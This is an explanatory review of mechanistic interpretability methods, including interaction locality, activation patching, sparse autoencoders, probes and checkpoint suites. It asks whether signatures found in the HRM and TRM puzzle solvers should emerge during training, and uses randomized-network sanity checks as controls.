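# Should interpretability signatures emerge during training? Features and causal reach across checkpoints

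## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure patterns in a trained network's internal numbers and offer some of them, called *signatures*, as signs of a particular computation. The risk is that a signature is only a *post-hoc statistic*, a pattern that a method finds in a trained network, perhaps very reliably, but that plays no part in how the network computes its output. One proposed way to tell the difference is to check whether the pattern develops during training.

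Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) proposed this check for their own measurement in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*. They disturb a network's internal state at one place in a puzzle and measure the *interaction locality*, the share of the resulting change that stays nearby. They write in their section on limitations and future work that this locality "should emerge, split, or reorganize over checkpoints" if it is the signature of a mechanism and not a post-hoc statistic. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training.

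The networks are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025. They solve mazes, Sudokus and the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark by repeatedly updating two internal states, a high-level state H and a low-level state L. HRM has a separate module for each state, while TRM applies one shared module to both. The names suggest that H plans and L carries out the plan. Miyanishi and Morimura treat that as a hypothesis, since the names are not evidence of how far an update reaches.

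They want a study of training to answer three questions:

- Do local moves appear before global segment planning? A segment is a unit larger than a cell, such as a corridor in a maze or a box in a Sudoku.
- Does the reach of the H state broaden when accuracy jumps? The place to look is the boundary between one high-level cycle and the next, where a disturbance can spread from a few cells to many.
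- Does TRM's locality emerge gradually, or only after stable iterative routines appear? With one module doing both jobs, any difference between H and L has to come from the way the network uses that module.

The paper itself analyses released models and leaves the training study for later.

### What the claim takes for granted

Call the values that one measurement takes over successive checkpoints of a run its *trajectory*. The proposal then contains three claims:

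1. A real mechanism leaves a changing trajectory, because training builds it. Miyanishi and Morimura assert this outright.
2. A post-hoc statistic leaves no such trajectory. They never write this down, but without it the contrast in their sentence does no work.
3. Local computation comes before global planning. They pose this as a question, and it is the most specific expectation in the proposal.

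"If it is a mechanism, it will change" and "if it is a mere statistic, it will not" are separate conditionals, and neither follows from the other. Someone who watches a pattern emerge and concludes, from the first alone, that it must be a mechanism has made an elementary mistake in logic. What the observation is worth depends on how often post-hoc statistics emerge too. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

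odds of mechanism after seeing change = odds before × P(change | mechanism) / P(change | statistic)

Emergence during training supports the mechanistic reading only to the extent that post-hoc statistics do not also change. As a hypothetical example, if 95% of real mechanisms change visibly during training and only 10% of post-hoc statistics do, then seeing change multiplies the odds of a mechanism by 9.5. If 90% of post-hoc statistics change, the factor is about 1.06, and a researcher who sees change learns almost nothing about the question, even after measuring every checkpoint of a long run.

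If mechanisms always change during training, a flat trajectory rules out a mechanism, whether or not statistics change too. The test can still fail in two unrelated ways. It can mistake statistics for a mechanism, because statistics also change during training, and it can reject a real mechanism that did not need to change.

A pattern with no role in a network's output can still change during training, because training adjusts the weights throughout the run and most quantities computed from them drift as well. The phrase "emerge, split, or reorganize" also covers a pattern that appears from nothing, one that divides in two, and one that keeps its size but moves elsewhere, so few curves other than a flat line would fail the test. Asking whether the changes coincide with jumps in accuracy is a much better test in this respect, since a pattern with no role in the output is less likely to change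 on the same schedule as the output, though a shared cause could still change both.

The paper's appendix already contains a small comparison across checkpoints of a different model, MTU3D, a large network that locates objects in three-dimensional indoor scenes. Miyanishi and Morimura report that MTU3D's locality under input disturbances is stable across checkpoints, and they reasonably present this as a control. But under a literal reading of their own test, stability would be a bad sign. The natural explanation is that the pattern formed before the earliest of those checkpoints, and showing this requires a checkpoint from before it formed.

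The expectation that local comes before global is a separate matter. A network could learn a rough route first and refine its individual steps afterwards, and both computations would be real. Finding the expected order would teach us something about how puzzle solvers learn, but it would not settle whether interaction locality is a signature.

### A maze solver, opened up

Judging any of this takes a handful of concepts, and one toy network is enough to introduce them. Imagine a solver that receives a maze as a grid, with the walls, the exit and the current cell filled in, and marks the cell to step into next. (HRM and TRM mark a whole path, but one step will do.)

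The solver's behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training starts from a *random initialization*, in which the weights are random numbers and the solver marks cells more or less arbitrarily. Each training step runs the solver on a batch of mazes, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Saving the weights at steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000 gives three checkpoints, and the first is the untrained network.

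When the solver processes a maze, each layer produces a list of numbers for every cell. That list is the *activation* at that cell. In the networks that Miyanishi and Morimura studied, the list has 512 entries, so we can picture the activation as a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

Suppose the activations at cells just before a dead end all share a direction in that space. That direction is a *feature*, and a person would describe it as "dead end ahead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term more strictly, requiring a feature both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any direction or pattern that stands for something a person can describe. The looser sense is more convenient for studying training because it leaves open whether the network uses the feature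 yet.

Features seldom line up with single entries of the activation. One entry may respond to dead ends, to the left edge of the grid and to long corridors, with no evident connection between them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its first half turns an activation *h* into a longer list of coefficients *z*. Its second half rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, the columns of a dictionary *D*, each weighted by its coefficient, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*. The usual recipe minimises

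‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ |*zᵢ*|

where the first term punishes bad reconstructions and the second punishes the use of many directions at once. For any given cell only a few coefficients end up far from zero, and with luck each of them means one thing. Miyanishi and Morimura used dictionaries of 2,048 directions for activations of 512 numbers. The luck does not always hold. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory, which is the worry about post-hoc statistics again in a slightly different form.

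A *probe* is a simple classifier, trained without a dictionary, that predicts a chosen variable from the activations, such as whether the exit lies to the east. If it succeeds on mazes it was not trained on, the variable is *readable*. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) stresses that this establishes little, because the information might be present without being functional, and a powerful probe might compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. The exit's position is part of the maze input, so a probe could predict the exit's direction from a solver's activations even if the solver never uses it.

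Controls help with this. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed language models through training and compared each probe with three others. The first read the network's activations at step 0, which shows what a probe can decode before any training. The second used only the input words, and the third received random numbers in place of activations. The step-0 probe bears directly on the claim about trajectories, because if it already succeeds, training did not create the readable variable, however the curve changes later.

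To find out whether the solver uses a feature, one has to interfere with that feature. *Ablation* means removing something and checking how the solver's behavior changes. For example, one can set the "dead end ahead" coefficient to zero, rebuild the activation, and see whether the solver now walks into dead ends. Miyanishi and Morimura ablate SAE features in this way, rank them by how much the output changes, and compute how much of each feature's effect stays within one corridor, box or object.

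*Activation patching* replaces an activation during a run and measures what changes downstream. Its common form uses two inputs, such as two mazes that differ only in whether the exit lies to the east or the west. We run the solver on the east maze and store the activation at the current cell. We then run it on the west maze, but overwrite the activation at that cell with the stored one. If the solver now steps east, the activation at that cell carries whatever determines the step. Kendiukhov describes patching and ablation as complementary. If patching in a component restores the right answer, the component is sufficient to restore it, and if ablating the component destroys the answer, the component was necessary. Miyanishi and Morimura use a variant with only one maze. They add random noise to the activation at one cell and measure how much the activations at all the other cells change.

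Either kind of intervention needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network. A feature or direction is *causally effective* when altering it changes the output more than a matched random alteration does. A variable can be readable but not causally effective at one checkpoint, and both at a later one.

The largest unit is the *circuit*, a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. In the maze solver, one component might copy "wall" or "open" from the neighbouring cells to the current cell, a later one might combine this with the direction of the exit, and the output layer might mark the best open neighbour. Barez and colleagues use *mechanism* for the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a behaviour, and treat a circuit as a description of it. These descriptions are often partial. For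 example, a circuit that accounts for a behaviour in every test may still omit a second pathway that does the same job.

### Checkpoints that anyone can download

All of these tools work on a checkpoint just as they work on a finished model, so tracing a trajectory requires a training run with many saved checkpoints. For most large models, outsiders get only the final version. The main exceptions are a few suites of language models that their developers released for research.

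*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known suite of language models with saved checkpoints. Its 16 models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on public data in the same order, half of them on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at initialization, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A thousand steps covers about 2.1 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 more checkpoints. The extra runs matter because a trajectory from a single run could be an accident of its starting weights or data order.

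The other main family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released what it calls the entire model flow, meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of data behind the model. For the start of training, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, beginning at step 0. Ai2 made these by rerunning the start of the original training. The rerun does not reproduce the original exactly, so a curve drawn from these checkpoints will not join perfectly with one drawn from the official checkpoints.

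Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents the newest suite as an update of Pythia's approach. The suite has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The update was due. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, so researchers can't use it to study the formation of many abilities.

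A checkpoint every 1,000 steps is often dense enough, but it can be too sparse for changes early in training. Biderman et al. found that the larger Pythia models start to do better on questions whose key terms are common in the training data from about step 65,000, and Pythia's checkpoints are dense enough to track a change that late. He et al. found that the matrix that turns a language model's last internal state into word predictions reorganizes much earlier in Pythia, mainly between roughly step 512 and step 1,600. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a measurement gets two points in that window. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used a list of Olmo 3 checkpoints with none between step 0 and step 1,000.

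Researchers also use only some of the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared models from several suites at about 20 checkpoints each, spread over up to the first trillion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for comparing the order in which skills appear, which was the paper's purpose. But Pythia passes step 1,600 after about 3.4 billion tokens, and a reorganization that quick would appear as a single jump between neighbouring checkpoints or be over by the first one. Without a measurement at step 0, a reader could not tell whether a pattern emerged early in training or was present from the start because of the architecture.

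These suites contain language models, not puzzle solvers like TRM, but a researcher can make TRM checkpoints with modest compute. Training TRM on mazes from scratch takes roughly 40 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, according to Miyanishi and Morimura's documentation.

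## How causal reach is measured, and what it shows in trained puzzle solvers

Miyanishi and Morimura track how a disturbance at one update of a network's state affects later updates. To interpret their results, one needs to know which state each update changes and what inputs it uses.

### The two states of HRM and TRM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built HRM from two transformers, networks whose attention layers pass information between all the cells of a puzzle. Every cell has one vector of 512 numbers in the low-level state z_L and another in the high-level state z_H. If x is the puzzle in vector form, and f_L and f_H are the two transformers, one cycle consists of T low-level updates and then one high-level update:

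z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)  (T times)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)  (once)

The released HRM runs two cycles with two low-level updates in each, and an output layer then converts z_H into an answer for every cell. That completes one pass. The next pass starts from the states that the last one ended with, and there can be up to 16 passes. (Papers on HRM call a pass a "segment", which has nothing to do with corridors and boxes.)

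H therefore changes more slowly than L, and the answer comes from H alone. Wang and colleagues took the idea from slow and fast rhythms in the brain. They described H as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and L for "rapid, detailed computations". The popular reading, that H plans globally and L works locally, comes from those phrases.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into TRM by replacing its two transformers with a single two-layer network. The puzzle x enters only the low-level updates, and this difference in input is enough for one set of weights to make both kinds of update. TRM has at most 7 million parameters on Sudoku, compared with HRM's 27 million, and it raised accuracy on hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 87.4%. On mazes, a 7-million-parameter version raised accuracy from 74.5% to 85.3%.

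Jolicoeur-Martineau also rejected the planning story, arguing that z_H is the current answer in vector form and z_L is working memory that helps to improve it. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) explains why training would produce this. The loss applies to the prediction from z_H, so training pushes z_H to encode the answer. z_L affects the loss only through z_H, so it can hold anything useful.

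The two accounts lead to opposite expectations about reach. A global planner should spread information widely. A state that stores the answer keeps a digit or path marking at each cell, so much of its content should stay there.

A puzzle solver also probably does not need two states. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a version of HRM with only the low-level module performs about as well. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own single-state version of TRM did much worse, falling from 87.4% to 71.9% on Sudoku. But in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a single-state model that beat TRM by 3.8 points on the same puzzles. Some entries of its state change quickly and others slowly, and the output layer uses only the slow ones. So a split between fast and slow may well help, but it does not require two named states.

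### Disturbing one cell

Miyanishi and Morimura call their procedure finite-noise activation patching. "Finite" distinguishes it from methods that consider only infinitely small changes. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the state b (either H or L) at every cell u.
2. Run it again on the same puzzle, but add random noise to the vector of one cell v in state a. The noise is σε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the strength.
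3. Record state b again and measure how far the vector at each cell has moved: A[u, v] = ‖z_b^patched[u] − z_b^clean[u]‖.
4. Add up the movement inside a neighbourhood N(v) of the disturbed cell and divide by the movement everywhere.

The result is the interaction locality of cell v:

L(v) = Σ_{u in N(v)} A[u, v] / Σ_{all u} A[u, v]

The score is averaged over disturbed cells and over 30 or 50 puzzles. It is called within-H when a and b are both H in the same cycle, and within-L when both are L in the same cycle. For cross-HH, noise is added to H in one cycle and H is recorded in a later one. The neighbourhoods stay fixed throughout and depend on the puzzle: the cells at most one step away along the path in a maze, the 3×3 box in Sudoku, and the connected object of one colour in ARC-AGI.

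Suppose a 3×3 maze has a path of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, that runs along the top row and down the right-hand column, with walls elsewhere. Noise at cell 2 moves the five vectors by 1, 6, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The neighbourhood of cell 2 contains cells 1, 2 and 3, so the locality of cell 2 is (1 + 6 + 2) / 10 = 0.9.

Whether 0.9 is high depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the same total movement had spread evenly over the five cells, the score would have been 3/5 = 0.6. This even-spread score is the *geometry-matched baseline*. It is 0.026 (about 3 cells in 115) in the real mazes, whose paths run to more than 110 cells, and 0.111 (9 cells in 81) in Sudoku.

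The neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell, which in the example is cell 2 and contributes 0.6 of the 0.9. A network whose cells never exchanged information would therefore score a perfect 1.

The noise must be strong enough to have a measurable effect but weak enough that the model can still compute. For Maze and Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura chose a strength intended to produce a *self-drop* of roughly 30%, where self-drop is the loss of accuracy at the disturbed cell. For ARC-AGI, they made the noise as strong as the signal. They set the strength without looking at the locality scores, so they could not tune it to improve those scores.

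Self-drop also helps identify misleading locality scores. Dividing by the total discards the size of the effect, so five movements of 0.02 give the same locality as five movements of 2. A disturbance that has faded to a weak, even spread would therefore look like information broadcast to the whole grid. For this reason, Miyanishi and Morimura treat a channel with a self-drop below 0.1 as diluted. They report that several of TRM's cross-level and cross-cycle channels on Sudoku are either very broad or limited by noise, so those scores need particular caution.

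### Local writes and broad spread

The within-H scores are above the baseline for both networks on all three puzzles:

| Network and puzzle | Baseline | Within-H | Within-H ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, Maze | 0.026 | 0.373 | 14 |
| TRM, Maze | 0.026 | 0.580 | 22 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.374 | 3.4 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 | 1.7 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | 0.384 | 0.619 | 1.6 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 0.314 | 0.754 | 2.4 |

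In all six cases, within-H is also at least as local as within-L. The gap is large for TRM on Maze, where within-H is 0.580 and within-L is 0.032, barely above an even spread. For HRM on Sudoku, the two are practically tied at 0.374 and 0.371, with overlapping confidence intervals.

This counts against the idea that H is the global state. Within a cycle, a disturbance to H mostly stays local, as one would expect if H stores an answer cell by cell. Miyanishi and Morimura still give H a role in global computation, based on its effects across cycles. For TRM on Maze, locality falls from 0.580 within a cycle to 0.039 across cycles, and on ARC-AGI from 0.754 to 0.434. They conclude that H writes locally and that repeated updates build these local writes into a broader solution.

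TRM on Sudoku is an exception, with locality rising slightly across cycles from 0.193 to 0.210. The architecture may be part of the reason. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best Sudoku network has no attention and instead mixes the 81 cells through a fixed set of learned weights. If the released Sudoku network has the same design, differences between TRM's Sudoku and Maze scores could reflect the architecture as well as the puzzle.

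Miyanishi and Morimura then tried the method on MTU3D, a model that locates objects in indoor scenes. They treated each object as a cell and roughly its seven nearest objects as its neighbourhood. When they corrupted one object's features at the input, the effects were concentrated among nearby objects, with a locality of 0.479 against a baseline of 0.359. Attention in the first layer was also local, at 0.438.

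In MTU3D's four-layer encoder, attention still favoured nearby objects, but restoring a single object's activation helped nearby objects no more than if the effect had been spread evenly across all objects. An analyst who looked only at attention would have concluded that the encoder computes locally. Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the shift from local to global computation depends on recursion, which HRM and TRM use but MTU3D doesn't. One comparison can't support that, because MTU3D also differs in size, task and geometry, and the encoder test restored activations whereas the puzzle tests added noise.

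### Other measurements of the same networks

Miyanishi and Morimura also measured locality with the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of an infinitely small change. If K[u, v] is the size of the effect of cell v on cell u, their Jacobian locality is K[u, u] divided by the sum of K[u, v] over all v, averaged over cells. The patching score uses a larger disturbance, counts neighbouring cells as local too, and divides by the total influence leaving a cell rather than the total arriving at it.

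The Jacobian measure reverses the order of HRM's two states on Maze. The L updates have a locality of 0.331 and the H updates 0.225, so L is the more local state. The same happens on Sudoku, where the values are 0.289 for L and 0.205 for H. SAE ablation, a third measure, agrees with the Jacobian on HRM's mazes, where more of L's features than H's have local effects.

The gap between the two measures is even larger for TRM's L state on Maze. Its Jacobian locality is 0.576, so more than half of the linear influence on a cell comes from that same cell. Under patching, the same state scores 0.032 and looks almost perfectly global.

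Miyanishi and Morimura tested whether the measurements agree about which cells are local by correlating SAE locality with Jacobian locality, position by position. The correlation was moderate for TRM on ARC-AGI (0.510) and HRM on Sudoku (0.478), but only 0.152 for HRM on ARC-AGI and below 0.03 in the other three cases.

Even the broadening across cycles depends on which state is measured. Between successive H updates of HRM on Maze, locality, the share of linear influence that stays at the same cell, falls from 0.900 to 0.462. Between successive L updates, locality is 0.263 just before the boundary between the two cycles, 0.261 at the boundary and 0.260 just after, so the L state shows no broadening there.

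A further analysis of Sudoku casts doubt on what the patching score means. Miyanishi and Morimura sorted pairs of cells by the rule that connects them (same box, row, column, or none) and left out each cell's effect on itself. In HRM's L state, pairs in the same column accounted for about 0.25 of the influence measured by the Jacobian, whereas an even spread would give 0.075. But the patching effects were near the even-spread level for every type of pair, including pairs in the same box.

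This suggests the high patching scores on Sudoku come mainly from the disturbed cell. Suppose a share s of the movement stays at that cell and the rest spreads evenly over the other 80, of which 8 are in the same box. The locality is then s + 0.1(1 − s). A share of s ≈ 0.30 would be enough to give HRM's score of 0.374, and s ≈ 0.10 would be enough to give TRM's 0.193. Both scores could therefore arise without any processing organised by boxes. The noise may simply have stayed where the researchers put it, as it might in an untrained network.

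It is therefore unclear what "mechanistic signature" refers to. Miyanishi and Morimura could fairly reply that patching is their main evidence and that the other methods measure different things. If so, the candidate signature is the ordering in which within-H is at least as local as within-L, since it holds in all six cases. But this ordering is a property of patching at one noise strength with one set of neighbourhoods. A claim that "locality" emerges during training could hold for the patching score but not for the Jacobian.

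### Which state carries the solution

A locality score measures how far a disturbance spreads, not whether the network needs the disturbed information to solve the puzzle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested that need directly by zeroing, freezing or replacing whole states in the released HRM networks for Sudoku and Maze as they ran all 16 passes.

On Sudoku, the solution is in z_H. Setting z_H to zero during a single pass lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first pass and 26.0 at the last, while doing the same to z_L never lowered it by more than 1. (Zeroing either state at every pass reduced accuracy by the same 19.3 points, so only the single-pass experiments separate them.) Replacing z_H at the last pass with the state from a different puzzle lowered accuracy by 66.7 points and moved the output towards the other puzzle's digits,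 while replacing z_L at that pass lowered accuracy by only 0.1.

The results for Maze are different. Replacing z_L with the state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth pass onwards, while replacing z_H had little effect until the last pass, when it cut the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that L holds the path while HRM works on it, and that H matters most when the network produces its answer. This is hard to reconcile with either account of the two states, because L holds the route, which is the closest thing in a maze to a global plan, and H does not simply hold the current answer.

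The measured effect also depends on the type of intervention. Zeroing z_L for a single pass on Maze never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points, but this alone doesn't show that L is dispensable. A plausible explanation is that the network can rebuild a blank L state from H and the maze, but can't detect when a well-formed state belongs to the wrong maze. If so, zeroing tests whether the network can recover the information in L, while replacing the state tests whether the network uses it.

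Rodrigues and Kang next tested whether variables that can be read from the activations also have causal effects. Linear probes on the last pass's H state detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell breaks the row, column or box rule, and with 95.7% accuracy whether a maze's output contains a valid path. They then removed each probe's direction from the activations, replacing z with z − (z·w)w, where w is the direction scaled to length 1. This did little damage, comparable to removing random directions.

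So these directions have no special causal role, though the network may still use the variables. Removing one direction out of 512 is a small change, and the same information may be available along several others. Some of the directions were also not reproducible. Dead ends, for example, can evidently be read from the H state without there being a single "dead end" direction to remove. When Rodrigues and Kang refitted that probe with different random seeds, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 or less with one another, about what one would expect from unrelated directions.

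Sparse autoencoders did not isolate the mechanism either. Rodrigues and Kang zeroed the 50 most active SAE features and compared the damage with that from zeroing 50 random features. On Sudoku, zeroing the top features lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and zeroing the random ones lowered it by 3.40. On Maze, the random features did slightly more damage, lowering the share of valid paths by 3.35 points, compared with 2.99 for the top features. The top features did clearly more damage at only one of the set sizes tested on Sudoku, 16 features, where accuracy fell by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for the random features.

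They conclude that HRM's computation is distributed across the state rather than dependent on a compact set of features. That may be right, but the results could also reflect how rarely most features fire. In the Sudoku dictionary they examined, 1,799 of the 2,048 features fired less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain only about six that fire more often. Zeroing a feature that is already zero has no effect. But both interventions pass the activation through the autoencoder, whose imperfect reconstruction can do damage by itself, and the comparison is with a run that has no intervention.

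Reconstruction error would also explain another result from Rodrigues and Kang, who retrained HRM with gradients through all the updates of a pass instead of only the last ones. In the retrained network, zeroing the top 50 features reduced performance by 29.64 points, and zeroing 50 random ones reduced it by 29.63. Two different sets of features are unlikely to matter so equally. Running the network on the reconstructed activation without zeroing any features would show whether reconstruction error causes the drop.

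This means that an SAE feature in these networks needs its own causal test before anyone follows it through training. It doesn't directly refute the SAE results of Miyanishi and Morimura, who ranked features by the effect of ablating them rather than by how active they were.

### Whether HRM reasons or guesses

In January 2026, Ren and Liu argued in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM does not work its way to a solution. They followed the combined state of H and L from pass to pass.

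On a single Sudoku, the error usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many passes, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The error falls smoothly with each pass only when averaged over many puzzles. Ren and Liu found that during these plateaus the state is often near a false *attractor*, a point that pulls nearby states towards it but decodes to a wrong answer. In one example they examined, the wrong answer broke fewer Sudoku rules than the grids immediately around it, so the solver could not leave it through small improvements.

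HRM also failed on nearly finished puzzles. Given a Sudoku with one row or even one cell missing, it often reached the right answer and then overwrote it, keeping the correct solution only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu blame the training data, which consisted of very hard puzzles, and argue that the model learns to stay at a solution only towards the end of training. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

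If HRM is guessing, more guesses should raise its accuracy. Ren and Liu renamed the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran HRM on every version and took a vote among the answers. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%, and it reached 96.9% when they also used the new training data and a vote among several checkpoints.

"Guessing" seems too strong a word for this, because a process that settles on grids with few rule violations is using the rules, even if it gets stuck. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same network as refining a solution step by step, and their evidence is mostly averages over hundreds of puzzles. Both descriptions can be true, because sudden jumps at different passes in different puzzles average out to a smooth curve.

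Ren and Liu tried to free HRM from false attractors by disturbing its state directly, and found that arbitrary disturbances usually made its behaviour unstable. Locality scores based on random noise at one cell may therefore measure how damage spreads through the network, which may differ from how information spreads in normal operation. Rodrigues and Kang instead replaced a state with one from another puzzle, which at least uses states that the network itself produces.

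The attractors also make an average locality score hard to interpret. Noise should fade when the state is deep inside one attractor's basin, but near the basin's border the same noise could change the whole grid to a different answer. A score of 0.37 could mean that noise spreads moderately on every puzzle, or that it barely spreads on most puzzles and changes the whole grid on a few.

The mix can also differ between checkpoints with similar accuracy. Ren and Liu took ten checkpoints, about 1,000 steps apart, from the second half of one training run. A vote among them solved 64.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for the baseline model. Neighbouring checkpoints were solving different puzzles, so a locality curve across them could change even if the network's overall ability stayed the same.

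## What untrained networks already show

Miyanishi and Morimura's test relies on the unstated premise that a post-hoc statistic does not change across checkpoints. The easiest place to check this premise is a network with random weights.

Suppose an analyst finds a feature in a maze solver that responds to cells beside a wall. The pattern may come from the *data*, since the walls are part of the input and almost any function of the input will retain some information about them. It may come from the *architecture*. For example, transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so preserve each cell's content at its position. Or it may be a *learned computation* that training produced because detecting walls reduces errors. Randomizing the weights removes the learned computation but leaves the other two, so training isn't needed to explain a pattern that survives.

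### Saliency maps and the edge detector

This method became widely known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map shades an image's pixels by how much they supposedly matter to the classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed these maps for trained networks, replaced the weights with random numbers, and recomputed the maps. They randomized layers either individually or cumulatively, starting from the output. If a map stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

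The simplest kind of map, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, changed as it should. Guided backpropagation computes the same derivative but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained network.

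Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the architecture, using a network with a single convolutional layer. The derivative at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the image's edges show up in the derivatives whatever the weights are.

Other methods gave mixed results, depending on how one compared the maps. With integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel by an averaged derivative, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the comparison took positive and negative signs into account, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

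Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks had to memorize these labels, which no longer had anything to do with the images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. This control is useful for studying training trajectories because if a pattern develops just as well on shuffled labels, its emergence is weak evidence of how a network solves the real task.

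A randomization test can also wrongly count against a method, depending on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a picture of a single digit, the edges and the relevant pixels are nearly the same, so a map that highlights one looks much like a map that highlights the other. Likewise, a locality score that looks the same before and after training on one set of mazes might differ on another.

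### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. (An earlier version had the blunter title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

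- the trained model;
- the model at step 0;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token appears, so that "dog" never looks the same twice.

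The main metric was an automatic interpretability score. A language model is given text examples that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words for sizes". A language model then uses the description to predict which marked tokens in other examples really activate the feature. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control was near chance. Among the smallest models, the randomized ones scored somewhat worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. The randomized models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The exception is a metric based on how much of the language model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This metric isn't meaningful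 for a random network, which has no performance to preserve.

Random weights may produce interpretable features partly because the input data is already sparse. If an input is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* at zero, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the same few coefficients active, and an SAE can find them. The architecture also seems to contribute. Heap and colleagues passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that its outputs could be sparsely reconstructed nearly as well as outputs from structured inputs. They left open whether the data or the architecture matters more in transformers.

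The features themselves did differ. One feature from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at step 0 fires on the word "trainers", evidently regardless of its meaning, since its top examples are about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. A description like "the word trainers" predicts perfectly when such a feature fires, so a random network can get a high score.

Heap and colleagues tried a rough measure of abstractness, the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens. It is zero for a feature that fires on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, while in randomized models it stayed lower and the features did not become more complex in later layers. The noise control also scored high, so entropy alone is not enough to identify abstract features. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and good descriptions,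 meaning they fired on many different tokens for a reason someone could state.

Another candidate is reproducibility. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more. Roughly half the features in the trained GPT-2 were stable. In a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability also had some connection to how much the model relied on a feature, since removing stable features damaged its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Tracking stability across training would take a lot of compute because it requires many SAEs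 at every checkpoint.

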